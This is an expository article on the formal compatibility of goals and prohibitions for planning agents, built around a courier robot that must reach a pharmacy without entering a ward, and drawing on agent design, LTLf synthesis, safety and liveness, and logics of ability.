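# When a planning agent can meet both a goal and a prohibition: compatibility of positive and negative specifications

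## Goals, prohibitions and what it means for an agent to meet both

Instructions to an agent often include both a goal it must achieve (a positive specification) and a prohibition it must obey (a negative specification). The two are compatible if a single agent, using only the actions it has, can guarantee that it meets both. Researchers in planning, program synthesis and agent design study when this is possible.

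Suppose a courier robot starts at a dock, D. It must reach the pharmacy, P, and it must never enter the ward, W. From the dock it can wait, take a short route into the ward, or take a long route to the lobby, L. The long route depends on a lift, and if the lift fails, the robot ends up in the ward.

| Where the robot is | Action | Where it may be next |
|---|---|---|
| D (dock) | wait | D |
| D (dock) | short | W |
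| D (dock) | long | L, or W if the lift fails |
| L (lobby) | on | P |
| W (ward) | on | P |
| P (pharmacy) | none | the run ends |

Can the robot guarantee the delivery and also guarantee that it never enters the ward?

The robot can easily meet either the goal or the prohibition alone. If it takes "short" and then "on", it is sure to reach the pharmacy, but it goes through the ward. It can also be sure to stay out of the ward by waiting at the dock forever, but then the pharmacy gets nothing. To meet both, the robot needs one way of acting that reaches the pharmacy and avoids the ward, whatever the lift does.

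### Environments, runs and strategies

Michael Laurence, Paul Dunne and Michael Wooldridge studied what they called agent design, the problem of deciding whether an agent exists that is sure to carry out a given task in a given environment. In *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (2003), they write an environment as a tuple ⟨E, e₀, Ac, τ⟩, where E is a finite set of states, e₀ is the starting state and Ac is the finite set of actions available to the agent. The rule τ takes everything that has happened so far, together with the agent's next action, and returns the set of states that may follow.

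For the courier, E is {D, L, W, P}, e₀ is D, and Ac is {wait, short, long, on}. If the courier chooses "long" at the dock, τ returns {L, W}. τ returns the empty set for an impossible action, and the run has terminated once every action gives the empty set, as happens at P.

The set {L, W} doesn't include probabilities, so W belongs to it whether the lift fails once in ten years or every morning. Leuştean (2024), in *Logic for Multiagent Systems*, a set of course notes based on Wooldridge's textbook, describes the agent and the environment as strictly alternating. The agent first picks an action, without knowing which of the possible states will result, and the environment then moves to one of them. So the robot commits to "long" before it learns whether the lift works.

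In general τ may depend on the whole history. Laurence and colleagues give an example in which the agent may never perform the same action twice, so an action's possible outcomes depend on the agent's earlier actions. The courier's environment is simpler because the current state and the chosen action determine the possible next states.

A run is an alternating sequence of states and actions that begins at e₀ and obeys τ at every step, such as "D, wait, D, long, L, on, P". An agent is a function, called its strategy, that assigns an action to each run so far. The model includes nothing else about the agent, such as beliefs, wishes or a body. The function is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the environment. A strategy that picks "long" at the dock has two possible runs, one for each behaviour of the lift.

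Laurence and colleagues don't allow an agent to halt at will; it must choose an allowable action for every run that has not terminated. An agent can therefore do nothing only if its designer has supplied an action for doing nothing. The courier can stay at the dock only because "wait" is one of its actions.

In *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, Stewart treats the arrangement as a game between two players. The agent tries to carry out its task, the environment makes this as hard as it can, and the design question becomes whether the agent has a winning strategy. A lift has no intentions, but treating it as an opponent provides a guarantee, since a strategy that beats a hostile lift also works with an ordinary one.

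### One strategy, every run

In the simplest case, a goal is a set G of states and a prohibition is a set B of states, and the agent's run must visit at least one state in G and none in B. The agent-design literature calls reaching G an achievement task and avoiding B a maintenance task. Stewart gives an everyday example of each: an internet search, which should quickly register whether it has found the data, and a web crawler, which should never gain access to data it lacks clearance for.

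Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge, in a related paper of 2003, built larger tasks out of these two with the connectives of logic. A variable stands for a set of states, and it is true of a run when the run visits one of them. A positive literal, x, therefore means "bring about one of these states", and a negative literal, ¬x, means "avoid all these states". Join one of each and the result is their finite conjunction problem: given an environment and the sets G and B, is there an agent whose every run passes through G and none of whose runs passes through B? If there is, G and B are compatible. With the quantifiers written out, where σ is a strategy and r a run:

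∃σ ∀r ∈ Runs(σ): (∃g ∈ G: g occurs in r) ∧ (∀b ∈ B: b does not occur in r)

Read aloud: there is a strategy such that, on every run this strategy can have in this environment, at least one goal state occurs and no forbidden state occurs. For the courier, G is {P} and B is {W}. (A state that appeared in both sets would be useless as a goal, because a run that keeps the prohibition could never visit it. The model avoids the case by tying each state to at most one variable.)

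The strategy comes first in the formula and the run second. A strategy may react to what the environment has done, but it can't depend on what the environment is going to do. Both conditions also sit behind the same pair of quantifiers, and this is where compatibility parts company with a weaker claim:

(∃σ ∀r ∈ Runs(σ): r visits G) ∧ (∃σ′ ∀r ∈ Runs(σ′): r avoids B)

This second formula holds for the courier, with "short, then on" as σ and waiting forever as σ′. It leaves open whether a single strategy can serve as both.

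Requiring an agent to satisfy the task on every run is a strict definition of success, and it is not the only one available. Leuştean calls it the pessimistic definition and lists two alternatives. On the optimistic definition, an agent succeeds if at least one of its runs satisfies the task. On the probabilistic definition, its success is the probability that the task is satisfied. The courier meets the optimistic definition because in one possible run it takes "long" and the lift works. The optimistic definition is very weak for a prohibition, since a robot banned from the ward would count as obedient if it stayed out on just one of its possible runs.

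The "finite" in the problem's name refers to a limit on the length of a run. In their own statement of the achievement and maintenance problems, Laurence and colleagues judge a run once it contains |E × Ac| actions, or earlier if it has terminated. The courier's limit is 4 × 4 = 16 actions, so a robot that has waited sixteen times has failed to deliver. In an environment where only the current state matters, the limit does not prevent an agent from achieving a goal it could otherwise guarantee. If the robot can guarantee reaching the pharmacy at all, it can do so without visiting any state twice, which here means within three actions.

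Stewart thinks goals and prohibitions call for different limits on the length of a run. People usually want a goal met soon and a prohibition kept for a long time, so he lets the runs of a maintenance problem be exponentially longer than those of an achievement problem. This is a fair objection to treating the two alike, and it is a problem for any combined specification, which has to judge each run by a single limit. The courier avoids this problem because its runs end at the pharmacy. Stewart also points out that without a limit the maintenance problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly, so removing the limit isn't an easy solution either.

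### What the answer depends on

Whether G and B are compatible depends on the agent's repertoire, the environment and the starting state, as well as on G and B themselves.

Suppose the robot gains a new action at the dock, "ramp", which always leads to the lobby. Then "ramp" followed by "on" delivers the goods without touching the ward, so the goal and the prohibition are compatible. If the robot instead loses "long", it can only wait at the dock or go to the ward, so the two are incompatible. Adding an action in a state where the robot already has something to do can never make a compatible goal and prohibition incompatible, because the robot can leave the new action unused. Adding one at the pharmacy could, because the run would no longer end there, and a robot that must keep acting might have nowhere to go except the ward.

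If the robot stays the same but the lift never fails, "long" leads only to the lobby, and the robot can guarantee both requirements. If the lift always fails, it can't. Each further outcome that an action may have adds runs in which the strategy must meet both requirements. In practice, a guarantee is most vulnerable to errors in these outcomes, since it holds for the environment as the designer described it. If the real lift can do something that τ leaves out, the proof doesn't cover the real building.

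A robot that begins in the lobby has one available action, "on", which leads to the pharmacy. A robot that begins in the ward has broken the prohibition before its first action. The states from which an agent can guarantee a specification make up its winning region. The lobby and the pharmacy are in the courier's winning region and the ward is not, so the remaining question is whether the dock is.

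Control engineers study the same problem, under the same name, for systems that move continuously. Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, consider a system that must settle at a resting point without ever entering an obstacle. There can be starting points from which reaching rest and avoiding the obstacle are "individually achievable but never simultaneously by the same control". Unlike in the lift example, the control alone determines the path, so a goal and a prohibition can clash even when there is no uncertainty about what an action will do.

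Engineers often use "compatible" in a narrower sense, though. They certify the goal with one function, which some control input can always decrease until the system reaches its target, and the prohibition with another, which limits how the system may move near the unsafe region. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) calls such a pair compatible if, at every state, some control input satisfies both conditions. This tests two chosen functions, whereas the finite conjunction problem covers every strategy the agent could have.

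### Satisfiable and realisable

The combined specification requires a run to meet the goal G and obey the prohibition B. It is satisfiable if at least one conceivable run meets it, whether or not any agent can produce that run. It is realisable if some strategy meets it on every run the environment allows. G and B are compatible exactly when their combined specification is realisable with the given repertoire and environment.

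The vocabulary comes from program synthesis, where it is still in use. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) expresses requirements in a temporal logic and calls a requirement realisable if some strategy satisfies it against every possible sequence of moves by the environment. It calls a set of requirements realisable if their conjunction is realisable. A goal and a prohibition together form a set of two requirements.

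### Where the question arose

Synthesis is the oldest of the three fields. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to construct a circuit from a specification that relates its outputs to its inputs. The inputs correspond to the environment, since the circuit must behave correctly whatever they are. *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner, 2016) traces the subject from Church's problem to recent practical tools.

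Research on synthesis has not always included an adversary. According to the brief history in *Reactive Synthesis* (Piterman, 2022), Büchi and Landweber were already analysing two-player games of infinite duration in 1969. In the early 1980s, Emerson and Clarke, and separately Manna and Wolper, left out the adversary and reduced synthesis to satisfiability, which suits a program that runs without outside input. At the end of the decade, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner brought the adversary back and made realisability the question to answer.

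Automated planning approached the problem differently. A classical planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. When actions can have several outcomes, a fixed sequence may not be enough, so planners look for a strong plan, one that reaches the goal under every outcome. Cao and colleagues note that this has much in common with synthesis, and *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) treats the two as closely connected. Agent design, the latest of the three, added environments that can depend on the whole history. Stewart identifies this and the environment's freedom to choose among outcomes as the essential difference from many similar planning problems.

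### How hard a question can be

The finite conjunction problem is a decision problem, which means that each instance, an environment with its G and B, has a yes-or-no answer. Theorists sort decision problems into complexity classes by how the computation needed to solve an instance grows with its size (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*, 2004). Results about compatibility use five of these classes.

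- A problem is in NL if a machine that is allowed to guess can confirm every yes-instance using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the instance's size.
- It is in P if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.
- It is in NP if every yes-instance has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
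- It is in PSPACE if an algorithm solves it with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, however long the algorithm takes.
- It is in 2EXPTIME if an algorithm solves it within 2 to the power of 2^p(n) steps, where n is the size and p is a polynomial. With p(n) = n, that allows about four billion steps at size 5, and at size 10 a number of steps with 309 digits.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

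"Size" means the size of the environment's description. The courier's environment fits in a table of six rows. Laurence and colleagues instead supply τ as a program, and a short program can describe an environment whose table would be far too long to write out. The same question about the same building can therefore look easy or intractable depending on how the building is described.

Proving that a problem is NP-complete rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P is strictly smaller than NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this claim as a famous conjecture, and it remains unproved. Proving that a problem is 2EXPTIME-complete rules out such an algorithm unconditionally, because theorists have proved that P and 2EXPTIME differ.

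## Writing down the required and the forbidden behaviour

The courier's instructions fit into two sets of states, G = {P} and B = {W}. Many instructions are harder to express this way, such as "keep out of the ward until you have delivered" and "don't visit the pharmacy after the ward", which concern the order of events. Ordinary English also often allows more than one reading, and the choice of reading can decide whether a goal and a prohibition are compatible, even if the robot and the building stay the same.

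### A language for runs that end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how things change over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking computer programs. Many programs run indefinitely, so LTL formulas describe infinite sequences. A planning agent, however, usually finishes its task and stops. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi examine LTLf, the version of LTL for sequences that end.

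An LTLf formula is built from simple statements that are true or false at each instant. For the courier these are D, L, W and P, each true when the robot is in the corresponding place. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) combine them, and temporal operators connect one instant with later ones. In the table, i is the current instant and n is the last instant of the run.

| Operator | Symbol | True at instant i when |
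|---|---|---|
| next φ | ○φ | there is an instant i + 1, and φ is true there |
| weak next φ | ●φ | i is the last instant, or φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ is true at some instant j from i to n, and φ is true at every instant from i up to, but not including, j |
| φ releases ψ | φ R ψ | ψ is true from i to n, or from i up to and including an instant at which φ is also true |
| eventually φ | ◇φ | φ is true at one or more instants from i to n |
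| always φ | □φ | φ is true at every instant from i to n |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first instant. The courier's combined specification is "eventually P and always not W":

◇P ∧ □¬W

The run D, L, P satisfies it. The run D, W, P satisfies only the first half, and D, D, D satisfies only the second.

"Next" (○) and "weak next" (●) differ only at the last instant, but this can make a goal and a prohibition incompatible. Suppose the robot starts in the lobby, its runs end at the pharmacy, and it must never go straight from the pharmacy to the ward. The formula □(P → ○¬W) bans the robot from the pharmacy, because ○¬W is false when there is no next instant. Weak next is true at the last instant, so the robot can deliver under □(P → ●¬W).

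Experts have written prohibitions that rule out more than they intended. DECLARE, a framework for describing business processes, has a pattern meant to keep tasks a and b from happening one right after the other. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali found that on finite runs the usual formula also prevents a from being the last task, which the informal descriptions in the DECLARE literature had all missed.

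### One run, one stopping point

Laurence and colleagues don't let an agent halt at will, but in LTLf synthesis the agent decides when the run ends. It acts until the run so far satisfies the formula, then stops. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a special action for stopping, called "done".

This works well for a goal but creates a loophole for a prohibition. At the dock the robot has not yet entered the ward, so the one-instant run "D" already satisfies □¬W. If each half of the specification could have its own stopping point, a robot that takes "short" and "on" would pass despite driving through the ward. Its whole run, D, W, P, satisfies ◇P, and the first instant of that run satisfies □¬W.

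Both halves of the specification therefore need the same stopping point, and the definition given by Weinhuber and colleagues requires this. For a set of formulas to be realisable, the strategy must guarantee an instant k at which the run so far satisfies all of them. k may depend on what the environment does, but it must be the same for all the formulas.

*Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a new goal while it is still pursuing an old one. Its definition requires every run to have a finite initial part that, together with the history so far, satisfies the old goal, and a finite initial part that satisfies the new one. These need not be the same initial part. If the old goal is "always not W" and the new one is "eventually W", a robot that waits once and then drives into the ward meets both conditions, although no single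 run satisfies both formulas.

The paper's algorithm is stricter than this wording. For each formula it builds an automaton, a machine that reads the run and accepts whenever the run so far satisfies the formula. The agent succeeds only when both automata accept at the same instant, so the algorithm would reject the robot above. The paper's theorem that the definition and the algorithm agree holds only if the definition is read as requiring both formulas to be satisfied at the same stopping point.

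The difference matters in one of the paper's test problems, where a vehicle drives between locations and sometimes gets a flat tyre. The old goal includes the problem's rules, such as never driving on a flat tyre, as "always" formulas. With separate stopping points, the vehicle could finish its first trip and then break those rules on the way to its next goal.

Whether the robot can meet both specifications also depends on when each one starts to apply. In incremental synthesis, the old goal applies from the beginning of the run and the new one from the moment it arrives. If the hospital bans the ward after the robot has come through it, the robot can still obey the ban, but that trip would have broken a ban issued while the robot was at the dock.

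### Reaching a goal, holding it or keeping it attainable

"Open the medicine cabinet" could mean that the cabinet has to be open at some point, ◇open. It could also mean that the cabinet has to be open when the run ends, ◇(last ∧ open), where "last" is true only at the final instant. Suppose the robot can open and close the cabinet, and it must never finish with the cabinet open. On the first reading it opens the cabinet, closes it and stops. On the second reading the goal and the prohibition contradict each other. (For the courier's delivery the two readings coincide, because its runs end at the pharmacy.)

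Someone used to infinite runs can choose the second reading by accident. On an infinite run, □◇P means that the robot keeps coming back to the pharmacy, and ◇□P means that from some point on it stays there forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite run both formulas mean only that the robot is at the pharmacy at the last instant. □◇P requires "eventually P" to be true at every instant, including the last, and because no instant follows the last, P must be true then. A designer who writes □◇P to describe a delivery round has therefore specified only where the robot finishes.

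A much weaker reading is that the goal must stay attainable, meaning that at every point some continuation would still lead to it. The courier can satisfy both this and the ban on the ward by waiting at the dock, since the long route would lead to the pharmacy if the lift worked. If the courier has to arrive, the goal and the prohibition are incompatible, because waiting never gets it to the pharmacy, "short" leads into the ward, and "long" may do so.

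LTLf cannot express attainability, because a formula describes the run that happens and attainability depends on runs that could have happened instead. De Giacomo and Vardi encounter the same limit with actions. LTLf can express that an action happens only when its precondition holds, but not that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds. Branching-time logics, which describe the tree of possible futures, can express attainability.

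Sometimes a designer wants an agent to reach its current goal while keeping later goals attainable. *Agent planning programs* (De Giacomo, Gerevini and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent's options as a network of possible requests. In its example, a researcher moves between home, work and the pub. Each link has a guard, which must hold before the agent may choose the link, an achievement goal, which must hold when the plan for that link ends, and a maintenance goal, which must hold along the way. Because the agent chooses its next link only after completing the current one, every plan must end in a state from which the agent can still carry out any request that may follow, and any request after that. For example, a plan that gets the researcher to the pub by spending the bus fare home would fail, even if it met its achievement and maintenance goals.

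### When the prohibition ends and whether the agent may stop

"Stay out of the ward and deliver the medicine" could ban the ward only until the delivery, ¬W U P, or for the whole run, ◇P ∧ □¬W. The original courier can ignore the difference, since its runs end on delivery. Suppose instead that the pharmacy has one exit, "leave", which leads into the ward, and that the robot starts in the lobby. The answer then also depends on whether the robot may stop:

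| | Robot may stop at the pharmacy | Robot must keep acting |
|---|---|---|
| Ban ends on delivery | compatible | compatible |
| Ban lasts for the whole run | compatible | incompatible |

In agent planning programs, a maintenance goal must hold up to the second-last state of the plan but may fail in the last one. The request "get to W while maintaining not-W" can therefore be satisfied, and from the dock the courier can do so in one step by taking "short". In LTLf, by contrast, ◇W ∧ □¬W is a contradiction. Designers of planning programs who want a condition to hold on arrival as well have to include it in the achievement goal.

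Whether an agent may stop matters even when it has no goal. If it may stop, or has an action such as "wait" that changes nothing, it can keep most prohibitions by doing nothing. If the courier has no "wait" action and must keep acting, it can't guarantee that it will stay out of the ward, because either route can lead there. A prohibition that an agent can't guarantee even without a goal is incompatible with every goal.

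Requiring an agent to stop can also make its requirements conflict. De Giacomo and colleagues give an example alongside their DECLARE results in which a must happen at least once, b must follow every a, a must follow every b, and the two must never happen at the same instant. If a and b are visits to two places, a robot that never stops can meet all four conditions by moving back and forth forever. If the robot has to stop, one visit comes last, and the visit that should follow it never happens.

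When runs can end, "always" covers only the run, so □¬W doesn't restrict what happens after the robot stops. If the robot parks at the pharmacy and a porter later pushes it into the ward, the formula is still true.

### Forbidding states, combinations or actions

The set B forbids each of its states separately, but many rules forbid a combination. Suppose the hospital's rule bars the robot from both the lobby and the ward. The robot can then only wait at the dock, so it can't deliver. If the rule instead lets it enter either one but not both on the same run, written ¬(◇L ∧ ◇W), it can deliver by any route, since every route goes through exactly one of them.

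DECLARE has ready-made patterns for rules of this kind. "Not coexistence" forbids two tasks from both occurring in one run, and "negative succession", □(a → ¬◇b), forbids b after a. The formula ¬◇(a ∧ ○◇a) limits a to at most one occurrence. It needs the "next" operator (○) because "eventually" (◇) includes the present instant, so without "next" the formula would forbid a completely.

A designer can turn a forbidden combination into a forbidden state by adding a record of the past to each state. The ward then becomes two states, "ward, lobby already visited" and "ward, lobby not yet visited", and the designer forbids only the first. Adding these records makes the environment larger, and with many forbidden combinations the compatibility question can become NP-complete even if every action has a single outcome.

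Rules about order are common for AI agents that use software tools. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list examples such as that an agent must not delete a resource unless it already owns it, or use a capability after someone has revoked it. They also show that whether a run breaks a rule can depend on how a designer records it. Suppose an agent acquires a file and hands it to a sub-agent, under a rule that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between. The run follows the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts work, but the same run breaks it if the log records that release after the sub-agent has finished. Some harms may not appear in the log at all. If it records only which emails the agent reads and sends, a rule about reading and sending emails won't catch a leaked password.

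Designers can also forbid actions instead of states. In *Modal Specifications for Composition of Agent Behaviors*, Farhat and Feuillade use specifications that list, for each situation, which actions an agent may take and which of these it must have available. All other actions are forbidden. A required action has to be one of the possible next steps, but it need not be the only one. In their example, two drones watch for fires in two areas. While each area has a drone, the drone in the first area may not fly to the second. If it returns to base for maintenance, the specification requires the other drone to move to the first area, which is more sensitive.

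Suppose the hospital forbids the courier robot from taking the action "short" instead of forbidding the state W. The robot can then take "long" followed by "on", which is sure to get it to the pharmacy whether or not the lift works. If the lift fails, the robot goes through the ward without having taken a forbidden action. The goal is therefore compatible with the ban on the action but not with the ban on the state. A hospital that wants to protect the patients in the ward needs the ban on the state, even though the ban on the action is easier to satisfy.

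In a modal specification every mandatory action is also permitted, so a single specification can't require what it forbids. But when a designer joins two specifications with "and", one can make an action mandatory in a situation where the other forbids it, and then no behaviour that reaches that situation satisfies both. Even without such a clash, the drones may be hard to control, because they can go back for maintenance without being told to. Farhat and Feuillade's controller has to allow for this, as controllers do in supervisory control, the theory of restricting a system when some of its events can't be controlled.

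### Safety and liveness

Researchers who verify programs sort requirements by how a run can fail them. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes these definitions precise. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and represents a run that ends by repeating its final state forever.

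A property K is a safety property if every sequence outside K has a finite initial part that no continuation can bring back into K. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation in K. With σ for an infinite sequence, σᵢ for its first i states, α for a finite sequence and β for an infinite continuation:

Safety: for every σ ∉ K there is an i such that, for all β, σᵢβ ∉ K

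Liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ K

"Always not W" is a safety property, because nothing the robot does after entering the ward can undo the visit. "Eventually P" is a liveness property, because any finite sequence of actions could still continue to the pharmacy. Goals and prohibitions don't always divide this way. "Deliver within sixteen actions" is a goal but also a safety property, because a robot that has used sixteen actions without delivering has failed for good. De Giacomo and Vardi note that "liveness" is an awkward name on finite runs, because the usual mathematical definition covers exactly those properties that no finite run can settle.

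Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but a direct proof is short. Given a property K, let S be the set of runs whose every finite initial part also begins some run in K. S contains K, and it is a safety property because a run falls outside S only if some finite initial part begins no run in K. Let V contain every run in K and every run outside S. Then the runs in both S and V are exactly those in K.

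It remains to show that V is a liveness property. If a finite sequence can continue into K, that continuation is in V. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside S, so they are in V too.

For the courier's combined specification, S is "always not W" and V is "eventually P or W". Together these are equivalent to the original pair. The split isn't unique, since V is weaker than "eventually P". Alpern and Schneider apply the same idea to "until". For the courier, ¬W U P splits into "the robot does not enter the ward before reaching the pharmacy" and "eventually P". Gumm's *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* derives the theorem from more general algebraic assumptions and characterises safety properties by sets of configurations to avoid, much like the set B.

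So every specification contains something like a prohibition and something like a goal, but this does not guarantee that an agent can satisfy both. Liveness guarantees little here, because Alpern and Schneider's second theorem shows that if there are at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. The earlier example, "always not W", can be written as the intersection of "avoid the ward, or end up staying at the dock forever" and "avoid the ward, or end up staying at the pharmacy forever". After a visit to the ward, some continuations satisfy the first property and others satisfy the second, but none satisfies both.

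In these definitions, a continuation can also be any sequence of states. A jump from the dock straight to the pharmacy counts as one, although the courier has no action that makes this jump.

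## Why a satisfiable specification may be beyond the agent

A jump from the dock straight to the pharmacy would meet the courier robot's goal and obey its prohibition, but the robot can't make that jump. A goal and a prohibition can be incompatible even if a designer finds a real route through the building that meets both and confirms that the robot can guarantee each one separately.

### Four conditions

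| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Some conceivable run meets the goal and keeps the prohibition. |
| Possible in the environment | Some run that this agent and this environment can produce does so. |
| Separately guaranteed | Some strategy guarantees the goal, and some strategy, perhaps a different one, guarantees the prohibition. |
| Compatible | One strategy guarantees both. |

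Compatibility implies the other conditions. If a strategy guarantees both the goal and the prohibition, then each is separately guaranteed. The strategy also has at least one run, because it always picks an allowable action and the environment always has a next state for that action. That run meets both requirements, so meeting both is possible in the environment. Every run of the environment is also a conceivable run, so the combined specification is satisfiable.

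None of these implications holds in reverse. An agent may be able to guarantee each requirement separately even when no run meets both. If the courier's lift always fails, the courier can guarantee delivery by going through the ward, or guarantee staying out of the ward by waiting, but no run does both. The requirements can even contradict each other. The courier can guarantee "eventually W" by taking "short" and "always not W" by waiting, but no conceivable run satisfies both.

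### The courier at the dock

The courier's combined specification is possible in its environment, and therefore satisfiable, because the robot may take "long", find the lift working and go on to the pharmacy. We can check the guarantees by looking only at what the robot does at the dock. "Wait" brings it back to the dock with the same choices, and the lift is as unpredictable as before. Every strategy therefore either waits forever or eventually takes one of the two routes.

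| What the robot does at the dock | Sure to deliver? | Sure to stay out of the ward? |
|---|---|---|
| waits forever | no | yes |
| takes "short", now or later | yes | no |
| takes "long", now or later | yes | no |

Each column contains a "yes", so the agent can guarantee the goal and the prohibition separately, but they are incompatible because no row contains two of them. The dock is outside the winning region, which consists of the lobby and the pharmacy.

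"Long" comes closest. It reaches the pharmacy on both of its runs and avoids the ward on one of them. A designer who tests the robot on a day when the lift works will see it meet both requirements. Waiting until the lift is safe doesn't help, because the robot finds out whether the lift works only by taking "long", and if the lift has failed, the robot is then in the ward.

### Some strategy for each, one strategy for both

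Separate guarantees that an agent can reach the goal and that it can avoid the ward do not guarantee that it can do both, because "there is" does not distribute over "and". There may be one strategy that reaches the goal and another that avoids the ward but none that does both, just as a key ring may hold a key to the front door and a key to the safe but no key that opens both. "For every" does distribute over "and": if a single strategy reaches the goal on every run and avoids the ward on every run, then it does both on every run.

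Write Σ_G for the set of strategies that guarantee the goal and Σ_B for the set that guarantee the prohibition. Separate guarantees and compatibility are then different claims about these sets:

Separately guaranteed: Σ_G ≠ ∅ and Σ_B ≠ ∅

Compatible: Σ_G ∩ Σ_B ≠ ∅

Σ_G contains every strategy in which the courier eventually leaves the dock, and Σ_B contains only the strategy of waiting forever. Neither set is empty, but they have no strategy in common.

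Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a framework in which this is easy to see. A Cartesian frame, as Garrabrant (2020) defines it in *Cartesian Frames*, is a matrix. Each row is an option for the agent, each column is a way the environment may be, and each entry is the world that results. If A is the set of rows, E the set of columns and W the set of possible worlds, the sets of worlds that the agent can ensure are:

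Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W | ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a·e ∈ S}

In other words, the agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S. Garrabrant's first example is an agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

The sets that an agent can ensure are closed under supersets, because a row inside S is also inside every superset of S, but they are not closed under intersection. Suppose the agent must have an umbrella if it rains, which allows {ur, us, ns}, and must not carry one in the sun, which allows {ur, nr, ns}. Taking the umbrella guarantees the first requirement, and leaving it at home guarantees the second. The outcomes that satisfy both are {ur, ns}, and no row lies inside that set, so the agent cannot guarantee both.

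Garrabrant then lets the agent see the weather before it chooses. This adds two rows, one for carrying the umbrella only in rain and one for carrying it only in sun. The row for carrying it only in rain has the entries ur and ns, so the agent can now guarantee both requirements.

The courier also fits into a matrix, if the columns stand for what the lift does when the robot uses it:

| | lift works | lift fails |
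|---|---|---|
| wait forever | not delivered | not delivered |
| "short", then "on" | delivered through the ward | delivered through the ward |
| "long", then "on" | delivered through the lobby | delivered through the ward |

Strategies that wait a few times before leaving would only repeat the second or third row. A later paper also titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) counts duplicate rows as a single act because they lead to the same outcomes.

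The only acceptable outcome, delivery through the lobby, appears once, so no row guarantees it. It is missing from the "lift fails" column, so knowing about the lift in advance would not help the courier, which needs another way through the building. In the umbrella matrix, by contrast, every column has an acceptable entry, so the agent only needs to know which column it is in.

Garrabrant calls a set controllable if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it. The agent can't do both at once, since no world is both inside a set and outside it. The difference between ensuring a set and controlling it led to an error in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), which considers an agent that may choose which of two games to play. Apart from a degenerate case, this agent can ensure exactly what it could ensure in at least one of the games. Garrabrant made the same claim about control,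 but withdrew it when a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. In one of Kumar's games the agent can ensure an outcome x but can't prevent it, and in the other it can prevent x but can't ensure it, so an agent that may choose between the games controls x even though it doesn't control x in either game alone.

The result about ensuring applies, for example, to a hospital that owns one robot that always delivers and another that always stays out of the ward. If the hospital can send only one, it can guarantee either requirement but not necessarily both.

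### The logic of "can"

Philosophers reached the same pattern of quantifiers by asking what it means to be able to do something. In the usual logic of possibility, "possibly p" is true if p holds in at least one accessible world. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny argued that ability doesn't follow two principles of this logic. The first is that whatever happens is possible, but a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once doesn't have the ability to hit it. The second is that if "p or q" is possible, then p is possible or q is possible, but a person drawing from a face-down pack can be sure of getting a red or black card without being able to draw a red card at will, or a black one.

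Mark Brown's *On the Logic of Ability* (1988) proposed a semantics that fits these examples. An agent can bring about p if there is some action open to it such that p holds in every world that may result. The courier's lucky trip through the lobby, like the lucky dart, doesn't show ability in this sense, because the same action could have failed. On this account, being able to bring about p and being able to bring about q don't imply being able to bring about both, because the two may depend on different actions.

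Marc Pauly extended this kind of reasoning to groups in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). In his coalition logic, the formula [C]φ says that a group of agents C can guarantee that φ holds after the next round of actions, whatever everyone else does. Pauly treated the agents together because the result of one agent's action often depends on what the others do at the same moment. Even if a single agent a can guarantee φ and can guarantee ψ, it may not be able to guarantee both at once, so [a]φ ∧ [a]ψ does not imply [a](φ ∧ ψ).

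Coalition logic describes one round at a time. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes whole runs, with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ meaning that the coalition C has a strategy that works against all replies. For the courier, this formula is true:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩◇P ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩□¬W

and this one is false:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩(¬W U P)

Each ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ introduces its own strategy, so the true formula lets the robot use one strategy to deliver and another to stay out of the ward. The false formula requires a single strategy that keeps the robot out of the ward until it delivers. That requirement is equivalent to the combined specification here because the courier's runs end on delivery.

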